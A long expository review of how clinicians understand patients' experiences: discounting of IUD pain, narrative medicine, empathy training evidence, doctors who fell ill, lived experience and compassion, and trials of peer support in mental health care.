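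An intrauterine device, or IUD, is a contraceptive that a clinician inserts through the cervix into the womb. In studies, 50% to 80% of patients called the insertion moderately to severely painful, according to Pharmacy Times' *CDC Recommends Use of Lidocaine for IUD Insertion in Updated Guidelines*. Many had taken nothing stronger than ibuprofen. *Pain Management for IUD Insertion in Primary Care* notes that guidelines had not recommended routine pain relief even though the pain was well known, and that public criticism grew as patients described their insertions on social media.

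In 2024 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its guidance, becoming the first body to recommend that clinicians discuss pain with every IUD patient and agree a plan based on her preferences. It also advised that lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, might help, either injected or applied as a gel, cream or spray. In May 2025 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists issued guidance that also covered procedures such as biopsies of the cervix and the lining of the womb. It told clinicians not to underestimate patients' pain, Lindell reports in *Doctors Finally Told to Take IUD Pain More Seriously*.

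Anyone could understand these patients when they said "that hurt", so their case is closer to the one Kidd and Carel describe, in which patients can explain an experience but their explanation has little effect on practice. Disbelief was probably not the only cause, though. The CDC's 2016 guidance mentioned only lidocaine injections, which can themselves hurt, and the evidence for gels and sprays was still not overwhelming in 2024, according to Medical Xpress' *Many doctors underestimate the pain of IUD insertion for women* (2024). A clinician could have believed every patient and still doubted that anything available would help. That doubt would be a reason not to offer lidocaine, but it would hardly justify failing to warn patients about the pain.

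Connecticut Public's *Doctors urged to treat pain for IUD insertion and other procedures* (2025) reports that other clinicians thought pain relief was unnecessary. They may have based this on experience. Patients' pain ranges from very little to agony, and a clinician who has fitted several hundred IUDs may take the calm patients as typical, though some of them may have been in pain and said nothing.

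### When is doubt reasonable?

The strongest objections to this use of Fricker's ideas have come from psychiatrists. In *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017) argued that people with mental disorders are even more likely to be unjustly disbelieved than people with physical illnesses. One of their cases is a man with psychosis who said he was the son of a famous Soviet leader, which turned out to be true. They urged psychiatrists to place more emphasis on believing patients.

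Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, reply that a few striking cases don't show what psychiatrists usually do, and that the bad ones already violate ordinary standards of good practice. They accept that bias by race and sex exists throughout medicine and is wrong, but they argue that race and sex don't affect whether a person knows she is in pain, whereas some mental illnesses do affect what a person can reliably report. They also think a clinician must sometimes disbelieve a patient for the patient's own good. In their example, a depressed man in an emergency department denies having tried to kill himself, but he has a nearly toxic level of acetaminophen (paracetamol) in his blood and marks around his neck. They fear that a doctor anxious to avoid seeming unjust would feel obliged to accept his denial.

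Crichton and colleagues need not accept that denial either. Kidd and Carel say explicitly that ill people are not always reliable. Kidd replied on the blog of the Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare project (2023) that patients still report injustices despite the standards Kious and colleagues rely on. Such reports don't settle how common unjust disbelief is, since a patient can feel unheard by a doctor who listened and disagreed. Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, criticised the field for lacking evidence, and Byrne, Carel and colleagues (2026) defended it while sympathising with some of their concerns.

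Kious and colleagues describe belief as a probability that a clinician keeps revising, and this helps to show where prejudice can enter. By Bayes' rule, when a patient reports something,

odds that it is true = odds beforehand × (*a* / *b*)

where *a* is the share of people who would say it if it were true, and *b* the share who would say it if it were false. Suppose half of the patients with some complaint are in severe pain. A doctor assumes that 90% of those patients will report severe pain and that 30% of the others will too. When a man reports it, the odds are 1 × (0.9 / 0.3) = 3, a probability of 75%. But the doctor thinks women exaggerate, and assumes that 60% of women without severe pain would report it. A woman who uses the same words gets odds of 1.5, or 60%. If he gives morphine only above 70%, he treats the man and not the woman.

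Whether he has wronged her depends largely on where the 60% came from. Fricker describes prejudice as typically resistant to evidence, so one test is whether he would give up the figure if the evidence went against it. Another is whether he treats similar cases the same way, which the viewers in Williams's experiment failed to do when they discounted pain only in the women they suspected. His reason for doubt should also be relevant to the claim. A blood test is direct evidence of whether someone has taken an overdose, but a patient's delusion about his ancestry is little evidence of whether his leg hurts.

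A reasonable doubter also checks the story. Kious and colleagues point out that psychiatrists who doubt a patient interview him again, call his relatives and read his old records, so a true story will probably come out. This is a good defence of doubting facts that other people can confirm. It works less well for pain, because no relative can confirm how much something hurts, so a doctor who doubts the patient at first may never change his mind. A doctor who doubts a report of pain also usually gives less care, whereas the doctor who doubts the suicidal man gives him more.

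The same formula explains how a clinician can hear many accounts and learn almost nothing from them. If she assumes that patients would complain just as often whether or not a procedure hurt, then *a* / *b* is 1, and even a thousand complaints will not change her opinion. If she is already certain that the procedure is mild, she may take each complaint as exaggeration and become more sceptical with each one.

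## Can attention to patients' stories be taught?

Rita Charon, an internist at Columbia University in New York, found while treating patients that she needed to know more about how stories work. She took a doctorate in English, and in 2000 she named the kind of practice that came out of it *narrative medicine*. In *The Shock of Attention*, Charon (2016) recalls avoiding the word "humanities" because it might have driven her clinical colleagues away.

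She had begun by writing down what patients told her and asking them to read it. They usually corrected some mistakes and then often said something was missing. In this way she learned about a stillborn child whom nobody had mourned and volumes of poetry that one patient had written in prison.

Charon also objects to the suspicion in ordinary medical language. If a patient says her chest doesn't hurt, her doctor may write that she "denied chest pain", as though she were being interrogated. Charon starts by asking new patients what they think she should know, and then listens with her hands in her lap, without typing or interrupting.

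### What happens in a class

Charon divides the work into three movements. *Attention* means taking in what a patient says and does as fully as an absorbed reader takes in a novel. *Representation* means giving it a form, usually in writing, because Charon believes people don't really perceive something until they have tried to describe it. *Affiliation* is the partnership with a patient or colleague that should follow.

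Charon describes a workshop for social workers, nurses, doctors and writers, most of them strangers to one another. They read the opening of Michael Ondaatje's novel *The English Patient*, in which a nurse in an abandoned Italian house washes a fatally burned pilot and feeds him a plum. In discussion, the group noticed echoes of Eden in the garden painted on the bedroom walls and religious imagery in the description of the man's body. The exercise is practice in attention because readers have to notice what a detail suggests as well as what it states, as a doctor must when a patient happens to mention that she now sleeps downstairs.

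Charon then asked everyone to "write about a room of care", for which she usually allows about five minutes. One person wrote about a patient's bedside twenty years earlier, and another about a childhood tonsil operation. Writing trains representation because the writer must decide who was at the bedside and whose point of view to take, and may discover that she can't remember what the patient said.

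Finally, people read their pieces aloud in groups of four or five. Listeners help the writer see what she unknowingly put into the piece. Charon hopes that colleagues who do this regularly will come to trust one another, and that the trust will carry over to the ward.

Students can practise representation by writing about their own patients in a *parallel chart*. They record test results and treatments in the hospital chart as usual. In the parallel chart, they write in ordinary language and include what has no place in the hospital chart, such as how a dying man reminds the student of her grandfather.

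No patient was in the workshop to tell a writer that she had misunderstood. Charon also describes a medical student who, looking at Max Beckmann's violent painting *Bird's Hell*, felt that he understood something new about his suicidal patient. He may have been right, but Charon doesn't report that he checked with the patient. Eyal and colleagues found asking more reliable than imagining. Charon's habit of showing patients what she has written is a way of asking, so it may reveal more than the novels do about what a particular patient feels.

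### Does the training work?

Narrative medicine has spread widely, but researchers have seldom tested it rigorously. *Implementation and Evaluation of a Pilot Narrative Medicine Curriculum* cites Remein and colleagues' review of 55 programmes, all of which included close reading. According to *Reimagining medical education*, a 2026 article, most studies of this teaching are small and short, and few have looked at long-term results.

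Much of the evidence is participants' opinions. Columbia Magazine reports that 82% of the students in an early study rated the parallel chart as beneficial, and that their teachers thought they had become better than other students at interviewing patients. Ahlzén (2019), in *Narrativity and medicine*, criticises a study of 12 medical students who had chosen to take a month-long course, half of whom already had a background in the humanities. The students said afterwards that they communicated better and had become more patient-centred, as one would expect from keen volunteers who had received a lot of attention. Ahlzén also sees no evidence that doctors need the tools of literary theory, or that a literary scholar would teach them better than a well-read clinician.

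The evidence on empathy training in general is much better, though most of it relies on lectures, role play and feedback rather than novels. *A systematic review identifying effective teaching methods and their combinations* (Ngo, Sokolovic and colleagues, 2025) covers 111 randomised trials with 11,111 doctors and medical students. On average, training raised empathy scores by 0.50 of a standard deviation, enough to put the average trained doctor ahead of about 69% of untrained ones, but the effect varied greatly depending on who judged the empathy.

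| Who judged the doctor's empathy | Trials | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Average trained doctor scores above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coders, or a test | 72 | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.83) | 75% of untrained doctors |
| Patients or others who dealt with the doctor | 23 | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.34) | 59% |
| The doctor | 10 | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.33) | 55% |

Ngo and colleagues preferred coders' scores wherever a trial had them, so the rows mostly compare different trials. Still, they suspect that some courses teach the behaviours that coders count. If a course tells doctors to check that the patient has understood, and a coder then counts how often they check, the doctors' scores will rise even if patients notice little difference.

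The effect was also larger when the comparison group received no training (0.71) than when it had the usual teaching in communication (0.37). The lower figure is a better guide to what a medical school would gain, since most schools already teach some communication. More than half of the trials had a high risk of bias.

*The role of training and education for enhancing empathy among healthcare students* (2025) covers 30 randomised trials with 3,486 students, and pools the results of 20 trials. Students' self-ratings rose by 0.45 of a standard deviation and observers' ratings by 0.29, a rise that could be due to chance. These results appear to contradict Ngo and colleagues, but the gain in self-ratings came mostly from nursing students, at 0.63. Among medical students it was 0.11, almost the same as the 0.12 in the table. Training therefore seems to have little effect on how doctors and medical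 students rate their own empathy. That doesn't necessarily mean the training fails, since self-ratings can fall even as students improve. The review grades its evidence as very low in certainty.

Reviewers disagree about which methods work. Wang, Habil and Ibrahim (2026) reviewed 43 studies and concluded that active methods, including role play and narrative medicine, improve empathy much more than lectures do. In the trials Ngo analysed, courses that included lectures or reading material did better than courses that didn't (0.59 against 0.24). Courses that had participants reflect on their experience, the category closest to narrative medicine, did no better than the rest. Wang and colleagues included studies that only compared students before and after a course, so Ngo's randomised trials deserve more weight. Both reviews could still be right if lectures work poorly alone but well alongside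 practice. Courses that combined the two had the largest effect in Ngo's analysis, but few trials tested them and the estimate was very uncertain.

A few trials have measured whether training practitioners helps their patients. *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* describes seven randomised trials that compared the patients of trained and untrained practitioners on outcomes including chronic pain, anxiety and satisfaction with the consultation. Patients of the trained practitioners did better by 0.18 of a standard deviation, which is a small benefit, but they got it without taking another drug.

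### How long do the gains last?

*A Systematic Review of Educational Interventions and Their Impact on Empathy* (Menezes, Guraya and Guraya, 2021) found that only three of 24 studies of empathy teaching had looked for long-term effects. *Effect of empathy training on the empathy level of healthcare providers* (Hurissa, Koricha and Dadi, 2023) reports a randomised trial of three days' training for staff at five Ethiopian centres that treat fistula, an injury usually caused there by prolonged labour. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* puts the effect at 0.55 to 0.60 of a standard deviation over three months. But the trial assigned whole centres rather than individuals, and with only five, one unusual centre could have produced much of the difference.

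Baugh, Hoogland and Baugh (2020), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Empathic Interventions in Medical Education*, found 12 studies that followed trainees for at least a year, most of which showed empathy falling. Baugh and colleagues suggest that medical schools might do better to select students with a record of helping others. However, most of the 12 studies followed students through the ordinary curriculum, so they bear on the dispute over whether empathy declines in medical school but can't show how quickly the effects of a particular course wear off.

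According to *From rule application to understanding the parties*, a meta-analysis of 110 studies found that empathy training had a small effect on sharing other people's emotions and a moderate effect on understanding them, but neither effect lasted. It also found a small effect on people's motivation to empathise and a moderate effect on their behaviour, and both lasted.

Trained doctors may therefore keep their new habits after losing any gain in insight, though it isn't clear that they gained much insight into individual patients. Ngo and colleagues define empathy as accurate understanding plus an appropriate response, and they count communication skills such as avoiding jargon, so their results don't isolate empathic accuracy. A direct test would have patients rate their own fear, ask trained and untrained doctors to guess the ratings, and compare the errors. But better habits could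 make a doctor more accurate without making her more perceptive, since a patient may tell her he is frightened if she sits down and stops interrupting.

### Patients who don't see their lives as stories

Narrative medicine has also met the philosophical objection that not everyone understands life or illness as a story. The philosopher Galen Strawson made the general case in "Against Narrativity" (2004). He rejected both the claim that people typically experience their lives as stories and the claim that they need to do so to live well. Some people, whom he calls *Diachronic*, feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the future. *Episodic* people remember their past but don't feel that it happened to the self they are now. Strawson counts himself among them and says he has no sense of his life as a narrative.

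Strawson does not experience his life as a story, and one such person is enough to refute the claim that everybody does. He needs more evidence for his further claim that looking for a story in one's life usually does more harm than good, which he offers only as a guess. He reasons that people who tell their life story tend to revise it and so come to misunderstand themselves.

Woods (2011) brought Strawson's argument into the study of illness in *The Limits of Narrative*. She mainly criticizes the sociologist Arthur Frank, who wrote from his own experience of serious illness that ill people need to tell their stories. He most admired the quest, in which the sick person becomes the hero and gains something from suffering. Woods objects that Frank treats one kind of story as natural to all human beings, when it may belong to a particular time and culture. She wants doctors to make room for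 other forms of expression alongside storytelling, such as metaphor, photography and music. For example, a patient who says that her hip feels full of broken glass has told her doctor something useful without telling a story.

Training in literature might make this problem worse. Readers of novels learn to expect that details matter and that events build toward an ending. A doctor who once traced a patient's symptoms to the unmourned death of a child may start to look for hidden grief in people who just have a bad back. Popular plots can also mislead. Wasson's *Before Narrative* describes survival memoirs that urge patients to be "fighters", which means staying positive and obeying their doctors. A patient who refuses this role can seem to have failed morally. Lawrence Langer, who studied Holocaust testimony, similarly resisted listeners' wish for a redemptive ending.

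Some defenders of narrative respond to Strawson by making weaker claims. As Ahlzén explains, the philosopher Marya Schechtman concedes several of Strawson's points but maintains that people need some understanding of how the events in their lives are connected, even if they rarely express it. Daniel Hutto argues more modestly that stories normally help people to understand and shape themselves, without claiming that anyone lives out a narrative. Ahlzén thinks that doctors should listen to patients' stories whether or not patients have a story of their whole lives. Even an Episodic patient can say when the pain started and what made it worse, and Strawson does not object to accounts of that kind.

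This is a good defence of listening, but it gives up part of what Charon believes. Ahlzén quotes her as saying telling our story "helps to make us who we are", which is much closer to the view Strawson attacks.

Charon lets patients correct what she writes about them, which offers some protection against a doctor imposing a plot on a patient's story. A patient who reads his doctor's account can cross out grief that she imagined. But he may be too polite to do so, or he may like her version because it makes him seem braver than he felt.

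## What did doctors who fell ill find they had not understood?

Doctors who become seriously ill can compare what they believed about patients with their own experience of illness. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, interviewed 48 such doctors, a dentist and a medical student for a project that led to his book *When Doctors Become Patients*. He spoke to each person twice, for two hours at a time (Klitzman, 2006, *Views and approaches toward risks and benefits among doctors who become patients*). Twenty-seven of the 50 had HIV, and the others had conditions such as cancer, heart disease and hepatitis.

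Doctors who fell ill found they had missed some plain facts about life as a patient. In *"Patient-time", "doctor-time", and "institution-time"* (2007), Klitzman reports that many had not realised how hard it is to wait for a test result, or how badly early ward rounds disturb people who are trying to sleep. One internist with cancer was taking a drug that causes violent diarrhoea, and nobody wrote the order for it until nine in the evening. She asked the junior doctor on duty to let her wait until the next day, but this caused such a fuss that she gave in. She got the drug at ten, on the first day she could leave her bed, and lay awake until two waiting for it to work. Any patient who had taken the drug could have told a doctor to give it in the morning, but the timing changed only after she refused a later dose.

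Other doctors had known the facts but misjudged how much they mattered. A psychiatrist who took lithium for bipolar disorder told Klitzman that the hardest part of the treatment was being 50 pounds overweight, and that her male colleagues in particular didn't take this seriously enough. Weight gain is a well-known side effect of lithium, so she probably knew about it before she took the drug. A surgeon heard the night before his operation that he had a 5% chance of dying, and he couldn't sleep. He thought he would have slept better if his doctor had given him a 95% chance of surviving, though he knew the two figures meant the same thing.

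Many of the doctors also said that since falling ill they were less likely to "blow off mild symptoms" such as nausea and fatigue. Doctors in the cancer trials often did not record side effects of this kind.

Finally, some had not known what being ill is like. An internist used to tell patients who tested positive for HIV that good treatments existed and that many people did well for years. When his own test came back positive, he was surprised at how shocked and numb he felt, and none of those facts helped. The neurosurgeon Paul Kalanithi, who died of lung cancer at 37, describes something similar in his memoir *When Breath Becomes Air*. He had already known that he would die one day, though not when, and the diagnosis did not change that, but now he felt it acutely.

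### Did they have to fall ill to learn this?

Doctors could have learned the facts about waiting, sleep and diarrhoea by asking patients. They could also have learned a good deal about how much a symptom matters, since patients can say what bothers them most. *'It gives you an understanding you can't get from any book'* (Woolf, Cave and colleagues, 2007) quotes a newly qualified British doctor who had watched a relative go through the unpleasant bowel preparation for a colonoscopy, and now wouldn't order one unless the patient really needed it. Though secondhand, this knowledge had the same effect as the psychiatrist's weight gain. It may have helped that the doctor cared about the relative.

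Rana Awdish, an intensive care doctor in Detroit, nearly died of a haemorrhage. AAMCNews' *Trading places when doctors become patients* reports that she overheard a colleague say she was "trying to die on us". She has written that the remark made her angry until she remembered saying the same about her own patients. According to Medscape Medical News (2017), she calls her illness "the education that I needed", but wouldn't want anyone else to have to go through it to learn the same things. She uses her story to train other doctors, which makes sense only if they can learn some of this by listening.

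If Paul is right that people can't know what a transformative experience is like before having it, then knowing what illness is like is the kind of knowledge most likely to require having been ill. Yet a doctor may not need this knowledge to treat someone well. In *A Leg to Stand On*, the neurologist Oliver Sacks describes an injury after which his leg no longer felt like part of his body. When he told his surgeon, the surgeon replied that nothing was the matter. Even without being able to know how this feels, the surgeon could have known that it happens. Bronze-grade knowledge, in Cath's terms, would have been enough for him to treat Sacks well.

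Doctors who fall ill may therefore learn few things that patients couldn't have told them, but being ill makes those things very hard to ignore. Klitzman finds it surprising that the doctors were so surprised, and he blames their training, which taught them to treat side effects without a medical diagnosis as unimportant.

### Becoming a patient on purpose

Some hospitals have tried to give healthy doctors the same lesson. From 1987, a hospital in Long Beach, California, admitted each year's six new family medicine residents as patients on their first day. *Teaching Physicians To Be Patient* (Brunton and Radecki, 1992) describes how the residents received false names, false insurance details and an invented illness. From the programme's third year, they also had a simulated disability, such as a leg in plaster or a patch over one eye. They stayed for about 18 hours, and most of the staff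 who looked after them didn't know who they were.

Before the stay, 37% of the 30 residents said they understood what patients go through, and afterwards 77% did. Brunton and Radecki questioned them again six months to four and a half years later, and 73% said the experience still made them rethink how they practised. They mentioned taking all blood samples at once, ordering drugs only for hours when the patient is awake, and telling patients when the doctor will come. These are sensible changes, all based on facts that patients could have told them. Nobody checked the residents' orders or asked their patients whether they noticed a difference.

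The stay may also have misled them. Beforehand, the residents thought that patients worried most about their prognosis, pain and death. Afterwards they emphasised comfort, privacy, control and not knowing what the staff were doing, and they remembered boredom as the hardest part. A healthy person would notice these things during a night in hospital, but the residents' first answer may have been more accurate for someone who has just learned that she has a tumour. Some of those who said they still didn't understand patients recognised this difference. One pointed out that he or she had no worries about money, family or health and "knew I could go home the next day".

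The programme also caused problems for real patients. A nurse complained that a resident was taking up time and resources in the emergency department. Patients on the psychiatric and addiction wards felt betrayed when they discovered that someone they had confided in was a doctor. The hospital stopped using the emergency department and both wards for the programme.

Most simulations are much shorter. Portieles Peña and Weber (*A Taste of Our Own Medicine*, 2025) had 58 students and residents spend 50 minutes wearing gowns and neck collars, walking on crutches, and tasting potassium chloride and thickened water. Afterwards, 98% said the exercise helped them empathise with patients. A doctor who has tasted potassium chloride at least knows one reason why patients don't take it.

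*'Walking in the shoes of our patients'* (Karvelytė, Rogers and Gormley, 2021) reviewed 77 articles on such exercises. In 87% of them the exercise seemed to benefit the learners, in 7% it made no difference and in 6% it did harm. Only about a fifth of the articles looked at longer-term effects. In some of the harmful exercises, people listened to recordings of hostile voices to learn what hallucinations are like. Afterwards they were less willing to help people with mental illness and more in favour of forced treatment. Listeners may learn from half an hour with headphones how frightening the voices are, but not how anyone lives with them.

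Hearing from a patient may correct this. In *Teaching empathy to medical students*, eight students tried a simulation of a condition and learned from a patient's story about it. The simulation led them to imagine how the condition would affect them, while the story also made them question their assumptions about it.

A much easier method is to remind doctors of pain they have already felt. Psychologists asked 36 medical students in London to rate the worst pain they had ever had and the worst they had seen in someone else, in random order. Students who rated their own pain first rated the other person's pain at 9.4 out of 10 on average, against 7.9 for those who rated the other person's first. The students who had suffered most did not give higher ratings, so the reminder seems to have mattered more than how much pain they had felt. The survey can't show that the higher ratings were more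 accurate, because nobody asked the people who had been in pain. But since clinicians usually rate pain too low, raising their ratings would more often help than harm.

### Did their practice change?

Nearly all the evidence that illness made people better doctors comes from the doctors themselves, and from an unusual group of them. Klitzman found his participants through emails, websites, newsletters and word of mouth. A doctor who had a heart attack, recovered and carried on as before had little reason to reply, and even less to write a memoir.

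Some of those who did reply described specific changes. A radiologist told Klitzman that he had always tried to give patients their scan results quickly, but now interrupts whatever he is doing to tell them. Others felt they could change very little. An internist with HIV understood much better how long patients wait when they phone the office, but thought that was just how the system worked. Most of the doctors who complained of waiting found it hard to acknowledge that they had kept their own patients waiting. Klitzman didn't interview the doctors' patients, so nobody knows whether they noticed any improvement.

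Doctors interviewed while still ill can only predict how they will treat patients later. In *'Reluctant pioneer'*, a study of doctors with long COVID, one said that several of them were ashamed of their earlier attitudes to patients. The same doctor hoped to become "a better and more empathetic doctor at the end".

Large surveys avoid some of this selection because they also reach doctors who don't think illness changed them. Woolf and colleagues cite a survey of 4,265 women doctors in the United States. All 141 primary care doctors who had had skin cancer said they advised patients about it or screened them for it, whereas some of the others did not. Doctors who had been obese or had high blood pressure were also more likely to advise patients about those problems. These were the doctors' own reports, and Woolf and colleagues describe the effect of illness on practice as not very large.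 The answers also show only which subjects doctors raise, not how well they understand the person who has the disease.

In a survey of 2,062 newly qualified British doctors, those who had been seriously ill felt less prepared for work than those who hadn't. Among doctors who had never been seriously ill, 61% of those with a seriously ill friend or relative felt prepared, compared with 54% of the rest. These results don't suggest that being ill prepares doctors better than watching someone else be ill. However, feeling prepared is a poor measure of how well a doctor treats patients, and illness may have interrupted some doctors' training.

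### Does having been there make people more accurate?

Psychologists have tested the more general belief that people understand a hardship better if they have been through it. In 2010 Sara Hodges and colleagues showed videos of new mothers to 60 women: 20 who had never had a child, 20 who were pregnant for the first time and 20 who had just given birth. The closer a woman's experience was to that of the mothers, the more concern she expressed for them, and the better understood they felt when they saw her responses. But women with closer experience were no more accurate about what the mothers had been thinking and feeling, and those who had just given birth tended to project their own experiences onto the mothers in the videos.

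With only 20 women in each group, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. *Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020) reports four larger studies, with 803 participants, in which the researchers expected to find such a gain. Participants watched videos of someone describing a bad experience, such as a fight with a parent or signs that a partner was cheating, and rated how strongly the speaker had felt each of several emotions. The researchers compared these ratings with the speaker's own. People who had had a similar experience were less accurate, and the researchers found the same result when they repeated the study with new videos. This was partly because the videos upset these people more, which may have drawn their attention to their own feelings. None of the videos in the first study concerned illness, and the researchers couldn't control who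 had had which experience, so other differences between people may have contributed.

One of Klitzman's doctors ran into this problem as a patient. She asked her physician to wait a week before reducing her steroids, because 16 people were coming to her house for Passover. He refused, and told her about the awful arguments in his own Orthodox Jewish home. She answered that her family wasn't like that and that she treasured the holiday. He had more experience of Passover than most doctors, and it led him to misjudge what the holiday meant to her. She reduced the drug on his schedule, had to go back into hospital, and held the meal there.

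Knowing about a group in general may be more useful than belonging to it. In *Reading Between the Minds*, Lewis, Hodges and colleagues had 161 people guess what new mothers were thinking. Guesses that matched common beliefs about new mothers tended to be more accurate.

### When experience makes people harsher

People who have come through a hardship can also be less kind to those who are failing to cope with it. In *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) first studied people who had signed up to plunge into icy water in Chicago. They all read about a man who wanted to take part but gave up because of the cold. Those who read it before their own plunge rated their compassion for him at 4.6 out of 7, and those who read it in the week afterwards rated theirs at 3.5.

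In a later experiment, people read about a teenager whose classmates bullied him. In one version he endured it, in another he lost control and injured several students, and in a third he committed the same violence out of grief for a dead sibling. The table shows how much compassion readers felt for him, on the same scale.

| What the teenager did | Readers who had been bullied | Readers who had not |
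|---|---|---|
| Endured the bullying | 5.98 | 5.68 |
| Became violent because of bullying | 4.89 | 5.43 |
| Became violent because of grief | 4.15 | 4.05 |

Readers who had been bullied felt less compassion than others for the boy who lashed out at his bullies. They felt slightly more for the boy who endured it, though that difference could be due to chance. They were not harsher toward the grieving boy, so they weren't simply stricter about violence. Ruttan and colleagues think people forget how strong their distress was but remember that they got through it, and so conclude that others should manage too. But when asked which of two teachers would punish the violent boy less, 99 of 112 people chose the one who had been bullied.

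The differences were modest, and a boy who puts classmates in hospital is an extreme case of not coping. Patients who don't cope are more likely to skip tablets or miss appointments. But Livne-Tarandach, Jazaieri and Rabelo (2024), in *Previously endured distress reduces the quality of the compassion extended toward sufferers*, found a similar effect at work, and Klitzman's doctors showed hints of it. They generally thought other patients worried too much about complications, and one told Klitzman, "I'm not a pill wimp like some of my patients".

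It may also matter whether the hardship is over. Ruttan and colleagues asked 227 people about an unemployed man who started selling drugs. People who were out of work themselves felt the most compassion for him (5.2), people who had never been unemployed felt less (4.8), and people who had been unemployed but now had jobs felt the least (4.4). More than half of Klitzman's doctors had HIV, which treatment controls but doesn't cure, so many of them were still patients when he met them. A doctor who recovers completely may remember being ill and still lose patience with someone who can't cope.

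## Do helpers with lived experience do better than professionals without it?

Many mental health and addiction services hire people because they have been through something like what their clients face. A *peer support worker* is someone employed or trained to help others with a condition they have lived through. The definition in *The effectiveness, implementation, and experiences of peer support approaches for mental health* (Cooper, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) requires a person with such experience, so it excludes automated "peer support bots". An *expert by experience* more often advises or teaches, for example by sitting on a hiring panel or training nurses, than helps clients one by one. *Participation in mental healthcare* reviews research that includes similar posts in Australia, called "consumer consultants".

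People with mental illness have supported one another for centuries, as Shalaby and Agyapong (2020) note in *Peer Support in Mental Health*, but health services have given them formal roles only in the last few decades. Addiction treatment gave peers formal roles earlier. People in recovery founded and ran the early treatment centres and promoted the belief that recovering addicts were the best people to help other addicts, or even the only ones. In studies from the 1980s and early 1990s, 60% to 75% of addiction counsellors were in recovery themselves. American "certified recovery specialists" still have to testify to their own recovery, according to *Bridge Over Troubled Waters?*, though they don't need a degree.

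Peer work in mental health has a more hostile history. From about 1970, former psychiatric patients in North America and Britain campaigned against forced treatment and set up groups they ran without professionals. Some called themselves survivors, of psychiatry as much as of illness. Peer support workers now do some of what those groups did, but many do it inside psychiatric services.

Supporters say that clients who distrust staff will believe a peer, and that meeting someone who has recovered gives them hope. A peer also knows practical things, such as how to get through the first week at home after months on a ward. Because she has been in the client's position, the two can meet more or less as equals. *Peer-supported Open Dialogue* lists equal power, mutual help and the use of experience rather than taught knowledge among the values that most kinds of peer support share.

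### The same job with and without lived experience

The fairest test of these claims is to have peers and professionals do the same job. Cochrane's *Involving adults who use mental health services as providers*, a systematic review from 2013, found five randomised trials that did this, with 581 people in total. Peers worked as case managers, coordinating clients' care, in four trials and led group therapy in the fifth. The peers' clients and the professionals' clients did not differ reliably in quality of life, symptoms, satisfaction or time in hospital. They also rated their relationship with the case manager similarly, which would be surprising if peers understood clients much better. But the peers' clients used crisis and emergency services less, by about a third of a standard deviation.

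The trials were too small to show that peers and professionals were equally good. The estimate for symptoms favoured peers by 0.24 of a standard deviation, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 in their favour to 0.05 against them. For satisfaction, the plausible range was from 0.69 against peers to 0.25 in their favour. The review concludes that no evidence shows harm from employing peers, but none of its trials reported on harm to clients.

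A review published in 2000 found similar results for addiction counsellors. It covered 16 reports that compared counsellors with and without a history of addiction. Clients thought the two groups equally effective, and treatment outcomes seemed no different, but the groups used different methods and saw addiction differently. In the Cochrane trials, too, peers spent more time face to face with clients and less in the office, on the telephone or with clients' families. So lived experience seems to change how people do the job, without much effect on the results researchers have measured.

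Lived experience may add little to a helper's skill. Much of a case manager's work is arranging appointments, housing and benefits, and an organised, kind person can do that whether or not she has ever been psychotic. But some of the addiction studies compared former drug users with counsellors who had graduate training. If the former users did as well, their experience may have helped them as much as training helped the counsellors. To find out, researchers would have to compare helpers with and without lived experience who had the same training, then make the same comparison among untrained helpers.

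Most people in the profession have been addicted, so the graduates may have learned about addiction from colleagues as well as clients. They may have gained what Collins calls interactional expertise this way. That would fit the similar outcomes, though we can't tell from the outcomes whether it is the cause.

The trials may also have measured the wrong thing, since they recorded what happened to clients, not how accurately helpers judged what clients felt or wanted. A peer may understand exactly why a client dreads going home but still be unable to find him a flat.

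### Adding peers to ordinary care

Most trials test whether clients do better when a service adds peers to its existing staff. A Cochrane review of six such trials, with 2,215 people, found no reliable benefit for quality of life, empowerment, satisfaction or hospital use. Three large trials have since produced conflicting results.

In *Peer-supported self-management for people discharged from a mental health crisis team*, Johnson, Lamb and colleagues (2018) recruited 441 people in England who had just come through a crisis. Everyone received a workbook for setting goals and planning what to do if they started to get worse. Half got it by post, and the others were offered ten one-hour sessions with a peer support worker who helped them fill it in.

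*Peer support for discharge from inpatient mental health care* (Gillard, Bremner and colleagues, 2022) reports the ENRICH trial, which enrolled 590 psychiatric inpatients in England who had already been in hospital at least once in the previous two years. Half were assigned to meet a peer worker on the ward and then regularly for four months after going home.

UPSIDES took place in Germany, Uganda, Tanzania, Israel and India. Half of its 615 participants had peer support straight away, for about seven sessions on average, while the rest joined a waiting list (Puschner, Nakku and colleagues, 2025, *Effectiveness of peer support for people with severe mental health conditions*).

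| Trial | Hope and recovery | Symptoms or functioning | Return to acute care within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Recovery slightly better at 4 months but not at 18 | No reliable difference | 29% with peers, 38% without |
| Gillard and colleagues | No reliable difference in hope; recovery not measured | No reliable difference | 47% with peers, 50% without |
| Puschner and colleagues | Hope slightly better; no reliable difference in recovery | No reliable difference | Not an outcome |

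Johnson's trial is the only one of the three in which peers seemed to keep people out of acute care, with about one fewer person returning for every 11 offered peer support. That would be a worthwhile benefit, but on a simple comparison of the two percentages, one more return in the peer group would have made the difference statistically unreliable. The peer group also spent no fewer days in acute care overall.

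Even if the benefit is real, it may have come from the workbook. Around 60% of people with a peer worker used it to write plans, compared with 28% to 44% of those who received it by post, depending on the section. A friendly student with no history of mental illness might have persuaded people to do the same. Johnson and colleagues accept that they can't tell which part of the programme worked.

ENRICH is better evidence on readmission, because it used hospital records that covered 98% of the patients. Its evidence on hope is much weaker, because only about half of the patients gave an interview at four months. Patients saw their peer workers only about six times on average, although the plan was for 14 meetings. Gillard and colleagues estimate that peer support reduced the risk of readmission by 12% among patients who took up a minimum amount of it. This estimate deserves little weight,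 because such analyses normally scale up the overall difference between the groups, which was close to zero here. Black patients seemed to benefit, with 60% lower odds of readmission, but there were few of them, and the result needs to be tested in another trial.

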